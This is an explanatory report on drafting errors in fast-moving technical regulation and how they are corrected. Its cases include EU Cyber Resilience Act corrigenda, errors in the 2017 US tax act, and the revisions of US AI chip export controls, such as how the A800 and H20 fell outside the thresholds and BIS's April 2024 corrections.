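# Drafting errors and their correction in fast-moving AI regulation

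## What is a drafting error in a technical rule, and how can it be corrected?

A drafting error is a mismatch between the wording of a rule and what its makers demonstrably meant. Governments regulate advanced technology largely through technical rules, whose effect depends on numbers, definitions, product lists and cross-references. The United States uses such rules to control exports of AI chips, and the European Union's AI Act uses them to determine which duties apply to which AI systems and models. Officials and legislators often write these rules quickly and make mistakes. Correcting a mistake requires an official act, and the choice of act depends on who made the rule and how much the correction would change for the people who have to obey it.

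### Five kinds of error

Ordinary regulation supplies examples of all five.

- A slip in the text, such as a lost word or a wrong digit. The US Export Controls Act of 2018, the statute on which the chip controls rest, dated a presidential order to 1991 when the order is from 1995, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes.
- A wrong cross-reference, which sends the reader to the wrong paragraph or the wrong law. Baryń and Kowalski (2024), in *Correction of Errors in Legal Acts of the European Union*, describe a regulation on animal feed additives in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, repealed the wrong acts and failed to repeal the right ones. The market had already felt the effects when the Commission put it right.
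- Under-coverage, a rule's failure to reach a product, person or act that its stated purpose includes. In one fisheries regulation the Commission left out a type of trawl, in every language version, and had to add it later.
- Over-coverage, a rule's reach over a product, person or act that its stated purpose does not include. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, once forgot to write an exception for utilities into a general rule, a case that Judge Randolph (2001) recounts in *Utility Solid Waste Activities Group v. Environmental Protection Agency*.
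- Conflict between provisions, where two parts of a rule give different answers to the same question. Another OSHA regulation that Randolph discusses seems to have contained two standards of different strictness. OSHA was lucky there, because the governing statute required the stricter one.

These kinds of error overlap because slips and wrong cross-references are defined by how the error got into the text, while coverage errors and conflicts are defined by its effect. A slip that drops one word, for example, can also cause serious under-coverage.

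### The Cyber Resilience Act corrigendum

That happened in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, published the Act on 20 November 2024 and a corrigendum to it on 2 July 2025. A corrigendum is a notice that corrects obvious errors in one or more language versions of an act.

Most of the Act's duties do not apply to products that manufacturers placed on the market before 11 December 2027. Article 69(3) makes an exception for the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents, which covers these older products too. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Rectificatif au règlement (UE) 2024/2847* (2025) shows that the French text had omitted the word *avant* ("before"), so it extended the reporting duty only to products placed on the market *on* 11 December 2027.

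The other error was in every language version. Article 64(10) exempts certain offenders from fines, including small manufacturers that miss the first deadline for a report. It originally lifted the fines in "paragraphs 3 to 9", but the fines for breaking the reporting duty are in paragraph 2. The wrong digit caused over-coverage, because small manufacturers were still subject to the fines the exemption was meant to lift. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changed the range to "paragraphs 2 to 9".

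The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated in *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) lists further errors in single language versions. The German text required manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities during "the expected product lifetime and the support period", which made the duty longer than in the other languages. The corrected version refers only to the support period, and the extra phrase reads like a leftover from an earlier draft. The Latvian text made the same duty narrower by omitting the words that extend it to a product's components.

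The Council dated its draft 17 June 2025 and gave member states eight days to comment. The corrigendum came out fifteen days after the draft, when the errors had been in print for seven months. An earlier correction, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), had appeared fifteen days after the Act itself. In March 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) proposed replacing "quality management systems" with "network management systems" in a French list of important products, which had included the wrong kind of product and left out the right one. A further draft from July 2026, in the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026), corrects five slips in the German text, including a sentence without its main verb. These slips remained twenty months after publication,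 even though professional lawyer-linguists check the law in 24 languages.

### Errors, outdated rules and changes of policy

Outdated rules can also look like drafting errors, as can policy changes that an agency presents as corrections. Suppose a law covers AI models trained with more than a set number of computing operations (a training-compute threshold), and developers later learn to build equally capable models with far fewer. The law now misses models that its makers would have wanted to cover, but the text matched their intention when they passed it, so it needs an update rather than a correction. When an agency presents a policy change as a correction, the new text matches what officials want now, but nothing on record shows that they wanted it when they made the rule.

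Telling these apart requires evidence of intent from the time of drafting. In the United States, the main source is the preamble, the explanation that an agency publishes with a rule. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the agency must use the preamble to set out the problem it is addressing, the facts it relied on, its answers to major criticisms and its reasons for rejecting alternatives. For EU acts, the evidence includes the recitals, which are numbered paragraphs of reasons placed before the binding articles, and the other language versions, which are all equally authentic.

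The EU Court of Justice's October 2025 judgment in *On Air Media*, described in *The duty to compare language versions of EU law* (Van der Jeught, 2026), shows how much other language versions can matter. An EU regulation on state aid treated firms in financial difficulty as ineligible but was lenient towards small firms that had existed for "less than three years". The Romanian version said "at least three years", which favoured old firms over young ones, and the error stood for almost seven years. The Court found the Romanian wording "clear and unambiguous", so someone reading only that version carefully would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. Readers could detect it only by comparing the other language versions and considering the rule's purpose, which was to go easy on recent start-ups.

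Comparing language versions cannot reveal every error, though. Drafters usually write EU acts in English, and, as Baryń and Kowalski point out, an error in the original passes into every translation. All the versions of Article 64(10) contained the same error, so the evidence had to come from the structure of the article. An exemption for late reports makes no sense if it omits the fines for late reports. Coverage errors are even harder to identify. When a preamble states a broad purpose but the rule contains a narrow list, the gap may be an oversight or the result of an unrecorded compromise. If it was a compromise, closing the gap is new policy, even if it looks like a correction.

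An agency cannot always correct a proven error without asking for public comment. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules on the continued use of concrete and other porous surfaces after spills of PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. Owners had to clean, paint and mark a surface if the spilled liquid was concentrated enough and the residue on the surface reached 10 micrograms per 100 square centimetres. In 1999 EPA removed the residue test without asking for comments and called the change a minor technical amendment. It told the court that somebody had misused the find-and-replace command in WordPerfect. Randolph accepted the explanation, but the court judged the amendment by its effect on the public and set it aside because it gave new duties to owners of surfaces with very little residue. He also rejected EPA's claim to an "inherent power"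 to correct technical errors in its rules.

### Who may change what

Technical regulation usually has three layers. The top layer is the statute, which only Congress can change in the United States and, for most laws, only the Parliament and the Council together can change in the EU. The second layer is agency rules, which are binding and which an agency makes under powers the statute gives it. The nearest EU equivalent is the delegated act, which the Commission uses to change or supplement non-essential parts of a law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The lowest layer is guidance, an agency's published reading of a rule, including its answers to frequently asked questions. An agency can rewrite guidance at any time but, as the Office of the Federal Register explains, must not use it to impose new requirements.

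An error in a higher layer therefore can't be corrected from a lower one. Congress had to pass another act to fix the wrong date in the Export Controls Act. It did so on 1 January 2021, more than two years after passing the original law, and made the correction effective from the date of the original law. The editors of the U.S. Code have less power than Congress. Where "this Act" in the same statute evidently referred to only one part of it, they printed "this subchapter" and added a note that they had followed "the probable intent of Congress".

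EU practice is a little different. Baryń and Kowalski report that Parliament and Council correct most errors in their laws by corrigendum, including some errors of substance, while the Commission normally adopts a new legal act to correct substantive errors in its own. They found only one case, from 2005, in which Parliament and Council had explicitly used a correcting act. How much a corrigendum may change is contested, and the EU AI Act has been a test case.

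The table sets out the main instruments. The Federal Register, in the first row, is the US government's daily legal journal.

| Instrument | Who issues it | How fast it works | Public consultation | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction notice (US) | The agency that made the error; the Office of the Federal Register for its own printing errors | Whenever the agency acts; for printing errors, normally within 12 business days of a valid request | None for trivial repairs; otherwise the agency needs a legal ground for skipping it | Yes |
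| Interim final rule (US) | The agency | Usually at once, on publication | Afterwards | Yes |
| Guidance | The agency, or the Commission in the EU | Days to months | Optional | No; the rule stays as it was |
| Non-enforcement announcement | The agency | At once | None | The rule stays on the books; the agency holds back |
| Corrigendum (EU) | The institutions that adopted the act | 15 days from Council draft to publication for the Cyber Resilience Act | None; member states can comment | Yes, as part of the corrected text |
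| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission | Months, including time for objections | Experts from member states, and usually a public feedback period | Yes, within the powers that the law grants |
| Amending law | Congress, or Parliament and Council | Months to years | Through the legislative process | Yes |

Most of the fast instruments have drawbacks. Correction notices and corrigenda suit errors that nobody disputes. Guidance and non-enforcement announcements leave the faulty text in place, which raises questions about how far anyone can rely on them. When OSHA forgot to include an exception for utilities in a rule, it sent its inspectors a memorandum telling them not to apply the rule to utilities. A court accepted this because both sides agreed that the rule was never meant for utilities.

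The interim final rule is the exception, since it can change the substance of a rule and bind people on the same day. It can also last much longer than its name suggests. *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) cites an analysis that found agencies did not replace 69% of their interim final rules with final versions under President Obama, and 82% in the first Trump administration. Comments that arrive after publication can expose errors, but the agency has to act on those comments to correct them.

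### When a US agency may skip prior comment

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the normal procedure for making a rule. An agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments, considers them, and issues a final rule at least thirty days before it takes effect. Amending a rule counts as making one, so the same steps apply to a correction unless an exception applies.

The most important exception for corrections is "good cause". The U.S. Code section *Rule making* (2023) lets an agency skip notice and comment when it finds them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must include that finding and a brief statement of reasons in the rule. A separate clause exempts interpretative rules and policy statements, so guidance needs no prior comment.

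"Unnecessary" is the natural ground for a correction because it covers changes too small for the public to care about. EPA (2000) relied on good cause for a notice on hazardous-waste combustors that it said "merely corrects errors". The notice also supplied something EPA had left out of an earlier emergency correction. "Impracticable" covers urgent cases, such as the Congressional Research Service's example of helicopter safety rules that a court upheld after seven fatal accidents in nine months. "Contrary to the public interest" applies when advance notice would cause harm. In the 1970s, for example, oil producers could have held back crude while they waited for an announced price rise.

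Courts read these exceptions narrowly. They want specific evidence of harm, and they have rejected claims of urgency from agencies that had waited six to eight months to act. Cost to industry is generally not enough either. This makes over-coverage harder to correct quickly, because the agency's reason for hurrying may be that firms are paying to obey a rule that was never meant for them. Under the Act, a rule that relieves a restriction can skip the thirty-day wait, but that alone does not exempt it from the comment requirement.

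An agency also cannot create good cause by declaring its own rule defective. In a 1982 case, a federal appeals court held that whether a regulation is defective is a question worth public comment. In April 2025, President Trump nevertheless directed agencies to invoke good cause when repealing regulations that they consider unlawful. Such a repeal may well be a change of policy presented as a correction, and prior comment is one of the few ways outsiders can test the agency's claim before the rule is repealed.

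Export controls are almost entirely outside this system. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the Export Controls Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, with two narrow exceptions, and from its sections on judicial review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the controls, can therefore skip prior comment without good cause. The section's main procedural requirement is that the President notify two congressional committees before any amendment and explain its purpose. An earlier export law had much the same exemption, but its section in the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, included a statement that Congress wanted controls issued as proposals, with a real chance to comment, "to the extent practicable". Section 4821 has no such statement. BIS can ask for comments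 on a chip rule, and often does, but exporters have no general right under the Administrative Procedure Act to see the text before it binds them.

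## Why do rules written quickly contain errors, and how common are they?

Speed lets drafting errors through in several ways. One is that people who cannot read a rule before it binds them cannot point out its mistakes. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, the largest overhaul of the US tax system in over thirty years, provides well-documented examples of others. It went from introduction to the President's desk in seven weeks (Wagoner 2022, *Technically Important*). The Senate passed it by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 224 to 201, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2017 Tax Revision (P.L. 115-97)*, and no Democrat voted for it. Osofsky (2020), in *Agency Legislative Fixes*, cites press reports of barely legible handwritten notes on the bill in its final stages.

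A year later the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose nonpartisan staff estimate the cost of tax bills for Congress, published an explanation of the act in which it flagged places where the text might need correcting. Osofsky puts the number at over 70 and Wagoner at more than 90, though both cite the same document.

### How the errors got into the text

Late changes cause errors when nobody carries them through the rest of the text. Before 2017, a business that refitted a shop or restaurant could usually deduct the cost over 15 years, while most other work on commercial buildings took 39. The 2017 tax act merged several kinds of refit into one category, "qualified improvement property", but the drafters forgot to add it to the list of 15-year property. Refits therefore fell into the 39-year default and did not qualify for the act's new immediate deduction of the whole cost, which covered only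 shorter-lived assets. A shop owner who spent $390,000 could deduct about $10,000 a year instead of $390,000 immediately. The House and Senate negotiators' report on the final bill described the period as 15 years, so there is little doubt about what they meant.

Staff caught some errors before the vote. On 18 December 2017, the Joint Committee's chief of staff wrote to the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee that two provisions did not match what the negotiators had intended (Barthold, 2017). One ended firms' right to set a loss against profits from the previous two years. It was supposed to apply to losses from tax years *beginning* after 31 December 2017, but part of the text said *ending*. A firm whose tax year ran from July 2017 to June 2018 would therefore lose the right a year early. Barthold's staff estimated that this error would raise an extra $1.3 billion over ten years and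 that the other, in the depreciation periods for buildings, would cost $1.0 billion. Both chambers passed the bill two days later with the wrong date still in it.

Borrowed definitions also cause errors, because a change to the original definition affects every provision that relies on it. The act created a tax credit for people who support relatives other than young children. To qualify, a relative had to have an income below the "exemption amount" defined in another section of the tax code. Elsewhere in the same act, Congress cut the exemption amount to zero until the end of 2025. As a result, almost nobody could qualify for the new credit. Osofsky notes that the official cost estimators also missed this and assumed that people would claim the credit.

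The 2017 act also borrowed tax rates when it simplified the "kiddie tax," which exists to stop wealthy parents from avoiding tax by moving investments into their children's names. The act taxed the children's investment income at the steep rates for trusts and estates. But the tax also covered benefits paid to the children of dead soldiers and some scholarships for poor students, so these families got large bills. This is over-coverage, even though the drafters wrote the rates they intended.

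Secrecy and short deadlines keep out the readers most likely to notice drafting errors. A specialist committee is supposed to work through a bill before the full chamber votes, but Osofsky describes how party leaders now often bypass the committees or rewrite bills after the committees have finished. One result was the "grain glitch" in the 2017 tax act, which let farmers who sold to a cooperative deduct 20% of their gross sales, while other businesses could deduct only 20% of their net income. On sales of $500,000 and a profit of $100,000, that meant a deduction of $100,000 instead of $20,000. Private grain dealers would have had reason to object if they had seen the text, because it gave farmers a strong incentive to sell to cooperatives instead. Advance notice can do harm, as with the oil price rise in the 1970s, but secrecy means that the people who know the products and the market don't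 see the text until it is law.

Errors also arise when many people write a text and none of them checks the whole. For *The Staffer's Error Doctrine*, Cross (2019), who had spent six years drafting federal statutes, interviewed current and former congressional staff and found that members of Congress usually approve the purpose of a provision, leave the wording to staff, and rarely review the text before voting. Some will not accept a summary longer than a page, and sometimes they get only a voting recommendation on a notecard. Cross considers this division of labour sensible because members have to vote on far more subjects than they can master, but it means that the people who decide a provision's purpose seldom check that its wording achieves that purpose.

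Senator Menendez, for example, proposed to stop businesses from deducting hush money paid to victims of sexual harassment. The staff who drafted the statutory language applied the ban to all of "this chapter" of the tax code, which covers individuals as well as businesses. Read literally, the act stopped victims who had signed a nondisclosure agreement from deducting their own lawyers' fees. Menendez blamed the mistake on members having to vote before they could read the bill.

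Numerical limits go wrong when nobody tests them on real cases. Rural telephone and electricity cooperatives are exempt from tax only if at least 85% of their revenue comes from their members. The 2017 tax act started counting government grants as income, to discourage states from luring businesses with subsidies. A cooperative with $9 million from its members and a $2 million grant for rural broadband would then get only 82% of its revenue from members and could lose its exemption. Checking the change against one cooperative's accounts would have revealed the problem. A limit on the computing power of exported chips carries the same risk if nobody compares it with the chips on sale.

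### What became of the errors

*“Technical Corrections” and Other Revisions to the 2017 Tax Revision (P.L. 115-97)* (Gravelle, 2021) traces the repairs up to April 2021. The table also includes a 2025 repair concerning a change in the rules on who counts as owning a company's shares. That change could bring a foreign company under US tax rules because its foreign parent also owned a US subsidiary.

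| Problem in the 2017 act | Repair | Time from signing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers' deduction based on gross sales | Amending law, March 2018 | 3 months |
| Credit for relatives that almost nobody could claim | Notice from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), 2018 | Under a year |
| Harassment victims' legal fees | Answer on the IRS website, February 2019 | 14 months |
| Trust rates on children's income | Amending law, December 2019 | 2 years |
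| Grants to cooperatives | Amending law, December 2019 | 2 years |
| Shop and restaurant refits | Amending law, March 2020 | 27 months |
| Wrong start date for the rule on losses | Amending law, March 2020 | 27 months |
| Foreign companies caught by the ownership rules | Amending law, July 2025 | 7½ years |

Congress backdated its corrections to the rules on refits and children's income, so people could reclaim what they had overpaid. But its correction to the ownership rules applies only to tax years that begin after 31 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes To International Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

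Better evidence of a mistake did not lead to a faster repair. The negotiators' report showed plainly that the refit rule was wrong, and senators from both parties urged the Treasury to fix it, but the Treasury answered that only Congress could. Congress left almost no record of what it had meant on legal fees, yet the IRS reversed the statute's effect in a few sentences on its website. Osofsky suggests several reasons for the difference, including public sympathy for the victims and the form each repair would have taken. The IRS could deal with legal fees in an informal answer, which nobody had both the motive and the legal standing to challenge. Changing the depreciation rules required formal regulations, with public comment and review inside the government, and the Treasury would have had to defend a reading that contradicted the statute.

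### Why Congress rarely passes technical corrections

Congress can fix drafting errors in a tax act with a technical correction, a law that amends the text to match what Congress originally meant. Traditionally, the tax staff of both parties, the Joint Committee and the Treasury drew up the list of corrections together and included only changes they all agreed on. The process was slow even for the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which had support from both parties. A resolution with the first corrections failed because the House and Senate disagreed about which changes were technical. Another attempt failed in 1987, and the corrections passed in 1988.

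Congress never passed a comparable law for the 2017 act. Representative Brady, the Republican chairman of the House tax committee, published a draft in January 2019, just before the Democrats took over the House. The committee's Democratic staff did not sign on to it. Congress later passed parts of the draft in other laws, mainly the pandemic relief act of March 2020, but did not enact much of the rest. One remaining error put single heads of household in the wrong group for rounding tax brackets, which rounds to the nearest $25 instead of $50. Gravelle still listed it as uncorrected more than three years after the 2017 act passed.

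Party conflict is part of the reason why errors go uncorrected. Wagoner cites interviews in which staff said that members sometimes block corrections to a law they dislike, because a law that works badly is easier to replace. Republicans had refused to help repair the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Democrats passed in 2010 without Republican votes, and Democrats responded in the same way after 2017. Corrections bills also attract unrelated amendments in the Senate, where leaders have less control over what members add.

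The other obstacle is a budget rule. Republicans passed the 2017 act through reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills through the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Every provision in such a bill must change government revenue or spending. To decide whether a correction does, the Senate compares it with the original cost estimate, which normally assumed that the law would work as intended. Relative to that estimate, the correction changes nothing, so it cannot go through reconciliation and needs 60 votes.

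Osofsky proposes measuring the budget effect of corrections against the law as Congress wrote it. A repair to the unusable credit for relatives would then count as a real cost and could pass by simple majority. This looks practical, since Barthold's staff produced such estimates for two errors before the act passed. It would not help with errors that do not affect the budget.

### How often US agencies correct their rules

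There is a rough count for agency rules. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that is generally critical of regulation, searched the Federal Register for final rules that corrected earlier ones. It found 1,829 from 2001 to 2014, or about 130 a year (*Regulators Made 1,829 Errors Since 2001*, 2015).

The Forum divided the number of corrections by the number of other final rules and got an error rate of about 3.5%. That implies roughly 52,000 rules over the period, or 3,700 a year. The 2014 figures, 141 corrections and a rate of 4.1%, imply about 3,400 rules that year, so the numbers are at least consistent. The rate was slightly higher under President Bush (3.6%) than under President Obama (3.3%).

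The Forum concludes that one rule in 30 contains an error, but its method can't establish that. It counted correction documents, and a single document can fix many mistakes. The rule on health insurance exchanges needed 16 corrections. Some rules also need more than one correction document, which raises the rate. The count mixes typing errors with serious ones and omits errors that agencies never noticed, handled through guidance or fixed in an ordinary amendment. The true share of rules with a mistake is probably well above 3.5%, but the share with a mistake that matters could be higher or lower than that.

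One of the Forum's examples was an error in a number rather than in a rule's wording. The National Credit Union Administration announced that it would impose 43 billion hours of paperwork, or more than 130 hours for every person in the United States. The correct figure was 9.9 million hours, and the mistake remained for months.

### Does haste cause the errors?

Osofsky and Wagoner both think that rushing makes errors more likely, and the mechanisms are plausible. But neither compares error rates in fast and slow laws, and the Forum did not sort its rules by how long they took to write. Its figures are slight evidence against the theory. Agencies had to correct more than a hundred rules a year, even though many of the Forum's rules had gone through months of public comment and a central review, in a process that the Forum says can take four to five years.

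Comparing individual laws does not settle whether haste causes errors either. The 1986 tax act is a poor example of a slow law. Osofsky cites it as a more deliberate law that still needed corrections, but Wagoner describes its passage as frenzied, with many details unresolved when Congress voted. The pandemic relief act of 2020 is more useful because it separates the effects of haste from those of party conflict. The Senate passed it 96 to 0, and it became law a little over two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It fixed several of the 2017 errors but introduced new problems. Payments for married couples who had filed taxes jointly went to a single account or address, so people who had fled an abusive spouse often got nothing. The IRS said it had no authority to issue a second payment.

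Length confounds the relationship between speed and errors. A law with ten times as many cross-references offers ten times as many chances to get one wrong, and the laws best known for their errors are also very long. Scrutiny is another confounder. Tax advisers read every clause of a tax act because their clients' money depends on it, and opponents of the 2017 tax act were glad to publicise its mistakes. A rushed rule that few people read closely may contain just as many errors without anyone recording them.

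Correction counts can also hide the effect of haste, because an agency that issues an interim final rule may fix its mistakes in the final version without recording them as corrections. A fair test would compare rules of similar length from the same agency, issued with and without prior public comment, counting all errors found over the same number of years, however they were fixed.

The timing of events within a single case is better evidence. Barthold's letter shows that staff had found the wrong date in the 2017 act and worked out what it would cost before either chamber's final vote. More time for reading would not have helped with that error, because the process also needed a chance to change the text after the reading.

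## How did the US chip export controls miss some products, catch others and get revised?

BIS does not have to take comments before it issues a chip control, and it has issued each main round as an interim final rule. The first round, on 7 October 2022, aimed to stop China from obtaining advanced computing chips, building supercomputers and making advanced semiconductors. BIS expanded the controls on 17 October 2023, effective 17 November, and corrected them from 4 April 2024, according to Covington's *US Export Controls Developments* (2024). The fourth round, on 19 November 2026, covered chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

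Some of the faults in these rules were limits that chip makers could design around. Others were plain mistakes in the text.

### Why the A800 escaped the 2022 rule

The October 2022 rule added an entry for AI chips, 3A090, to the Commerce Control List, which lists goods that may need an export licence. The entry covered only chips that both had computing power of at least 4,800 on the scale BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

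TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. By Nvidia's published figures, its A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations or 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both give a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16 or 624 × 8). Its link to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the A100 met both conditions.

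About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It had the same TPP of 4,992, but Nvidia had cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second, and the rule covered only chips that met every condition. A slower link matters most when thousands of chips train one model together, and engineers can partly make up for it by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The A800 was therefore a close substitute for the A100.

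This was under-coverage, since the rule was supposed to deny China that kind of computing power. BIS included the link condition on purpose and worded it as intended, but underestimated how easily a chip maker could reduce link speed and keep everything else.

The rule restricted Americans' support for advanced chip factories in China, but companies could not tell whether this applied to office staff. Three weeks after the rule came out, BIS said in an FAQ that clerical work such as arranging shipments was not covered. BIS could not have used an FAQ to restrict the A800, because guidance cannot add a requirement that the rule lacks.

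### What the 2023 limits caught and missed

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now fell under the entry, which caught the A800. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The new limits had two tiers:

- The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
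- The lower tier covers less powerful chips designed or marketed for data centres. A chip falls into it with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Without a density limit, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small, efficient chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, told BIS that it saw no logical reason to deny an exemption to a data-centre chip with a TPP below 4,800 just because its density reached 5.92. The association was asking BIS to state a reason, and the risk that buyers would combine small chips is a plausible one.

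Dropping the link condition also brought Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, under the controls. The 2022 rule had missed it because it has no fast link to other chips. The 2023 rule exempted chips for uses outside data centres only if their TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,280.

The rule that covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card, also included an exception for such products. Exporters could send powerful chips to China without a licence if the chips were not meant for data centres and BIS had advance notice. People also use the RTX 4090 for AI work, so covering it did not plainly go beyond the rule's purpose. Nvidia responded with a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

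Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese data centres. It is a cut-down relative of the H100, the successor to the A100. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 below the first limit in the lower tier. The other limit in that tier required a density of 3.2. Nvidia had switched off much of the circuitry on a large chip of about 814 square millimetres, so the H20's density was only 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814) and it fell below both limits.

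| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link (gigabytes per second) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Caught | Caught |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Missed | Caught |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Caught | Caught |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,280 | 64 | Missed | Caught, with an exception available |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Missed | Missed |

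The H20 also exposed a limit of TPP, which measures computing power but not how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. When a trained language model answers questions, the chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's computing power on paper, but it could move 4 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. Its performance when running models was therefore much closer to the H100's than its computing power was.

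### Licensing by letter

BIS restricted the H20 without changing the rule. Its regulations allow it to tell a company that a particular product needs a licence because of the risk of a forbidden use. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for export to China. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia expected the change to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

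The government had used this power on Nvidia before. In August 2022 it required licences for the A100 and H100, six weeks before the first chip rule. In October 2023 it told Nvidia that the new limits applied to its data-centre chips immediately, though the published rule was not due to take effect until 17 November.

A letter is the fastest way to close a gap, and it can use a measure that the rule lacks, as the requirement for Nvidia's H20 did with memory speed. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so the government had to notify AMD separately about a similar chip, the MI308. BIS also does not normally publish these letters. Someone who read entry 3A090 carefully in May 2025 would have concluded that the H20 could be exported to China without a license, and no correction notice recorded that the public text no longer matched the actual requirement.

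In January 2026, BIS again revised its rules on chip sales to China with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a final rule that it labelled a change of policy. The rule's conditions include capping a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States.

### The corrections of April 2024

The labelling was less clear in the corrections rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 29 March 2024. The rule took effect on 4 April, and BIS accepted comments until 29 April. It ran to 166 pages, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024). BIS said in the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), that it was correcting "inadvertent errors" in the two October 2023 rules and adding clarifications. The rule made four kinds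 of change.

Some of the errors were slips. In the entry for chipmaking equipment, BIS had written a pressure as 13.33 kilopascals instead of 13.33 pascals, a thousand times too high. It had also referred readers in eleven places to "Note 4" of the AI chip entry, which did not exist. BIS explained that it had deleted the note before publication without updating the references. The same failure to carry a late change through the text put shop refits in the wrong category in the 2017 tax act.

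The most serious error loosened controls on some of the products the rule was meant to restrict. Some powerful computers had long needed a licence for export to every country except Canada, for national security reasons. In October 2023 BIS added paragraphs marked ".z" to make computers and other products containing advanced AI chips easier to identify. But it listed these products as controlled only for "regional stability", which applied to far fewer countries. As a result, a computer that needed a licence for export to France would no longer need one if its maker put an advanced AI chip in it.

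BIS acknowledged that the error's effect was "in essence" a decontrol for many destinations. It also noted that exporters could have inserted a chip just to qualify for easier terms. The error was in force for four and a half months. The evidence of what the drafters intended is unusually good, because nobody would design a control that relaxes when the product becomes more powerful.

A second case of under-coverage is harder to judge from outside, because readers had only BIS's word that it was a mistake. Several of the October controls did not cover the blank plates used to make masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing chips. The masks carry a chip's pattern. BIS said that it had left the plates out unintentionally, and it gave a sensible reason for including them, since advanced chips require this kind of lithography. But one provision had placed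 the plates within an exception, which is harder to do by accident than leaving them out.

Errors that made the rules too broad were less common. BIS publishes a model certificate that suppliers can use to assure customers that a product complies with the supercomputer controls. The October version referred to all countries under a US arms embargo, but the control covered only China and Macau. Another provision ruled out every licence exception, although a different part of the regulations listed exceptions that exporters could use. BIS corrected both inconsistencies.

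Other changes were new policy. Under the heading "Clarification of § 744.23(d) To Improve Understanding", BIS rewrote the standards by which it judges licence applications. According to *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, BIS had previously presumed that it would approve an application if a foreign product outside the controls could do the same job, but would now decide such applications case by case. It also extended its presumption of refusal to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. Both changes may have been good policy, but nothing in the October text suggests that BIS had originally intended them.

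The rule included a savings clause, which let goods already on the dock or on their way to port on 4 April leave under the old rule until 6 May.

### One exception becomes two

The longest correction concerned the exception for gaming cards and other less sensitive products, which BIS had named Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) in October 2023. Some transactions under it needed no notice to BIS despite the name, and exporters had to work out from the details which ones required it. The April rule gave the transactions that needed no notice a separate name, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).

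An RTX 4090 illustrates the difference between NAC and ACA, if BIS accepts that it is not a data-centre product. Under NAC, an exporter sending one to a company in China needs a purchase order and must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipment, providing the card's TPP, its density and a data sheet. Under ACA, an exporter sending the same card to a Vietnamese company in Vietnam needs the purchase order but does not have to notify BIS. ACA also covers transfers of the card between companies inside China.

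The split fixed one problem but created a mismatch between the rule's preamble and its binding text. In the preamble, BIS described ACA as covering transfers within a country to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, but the binding text left them out. An exporter could therefore use NAC to ship a card from the United States to a Chinese-owned company in Hanoi, but another firm in Hanoi could not use either exception to transfer the same card to that company. Akin Gump and the Semiconductor Industry Association both noticed the mismatch, and Akin Gump thought BIS had probably intended the broader coverage described in the preamble.

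### What the industry said was still wrong

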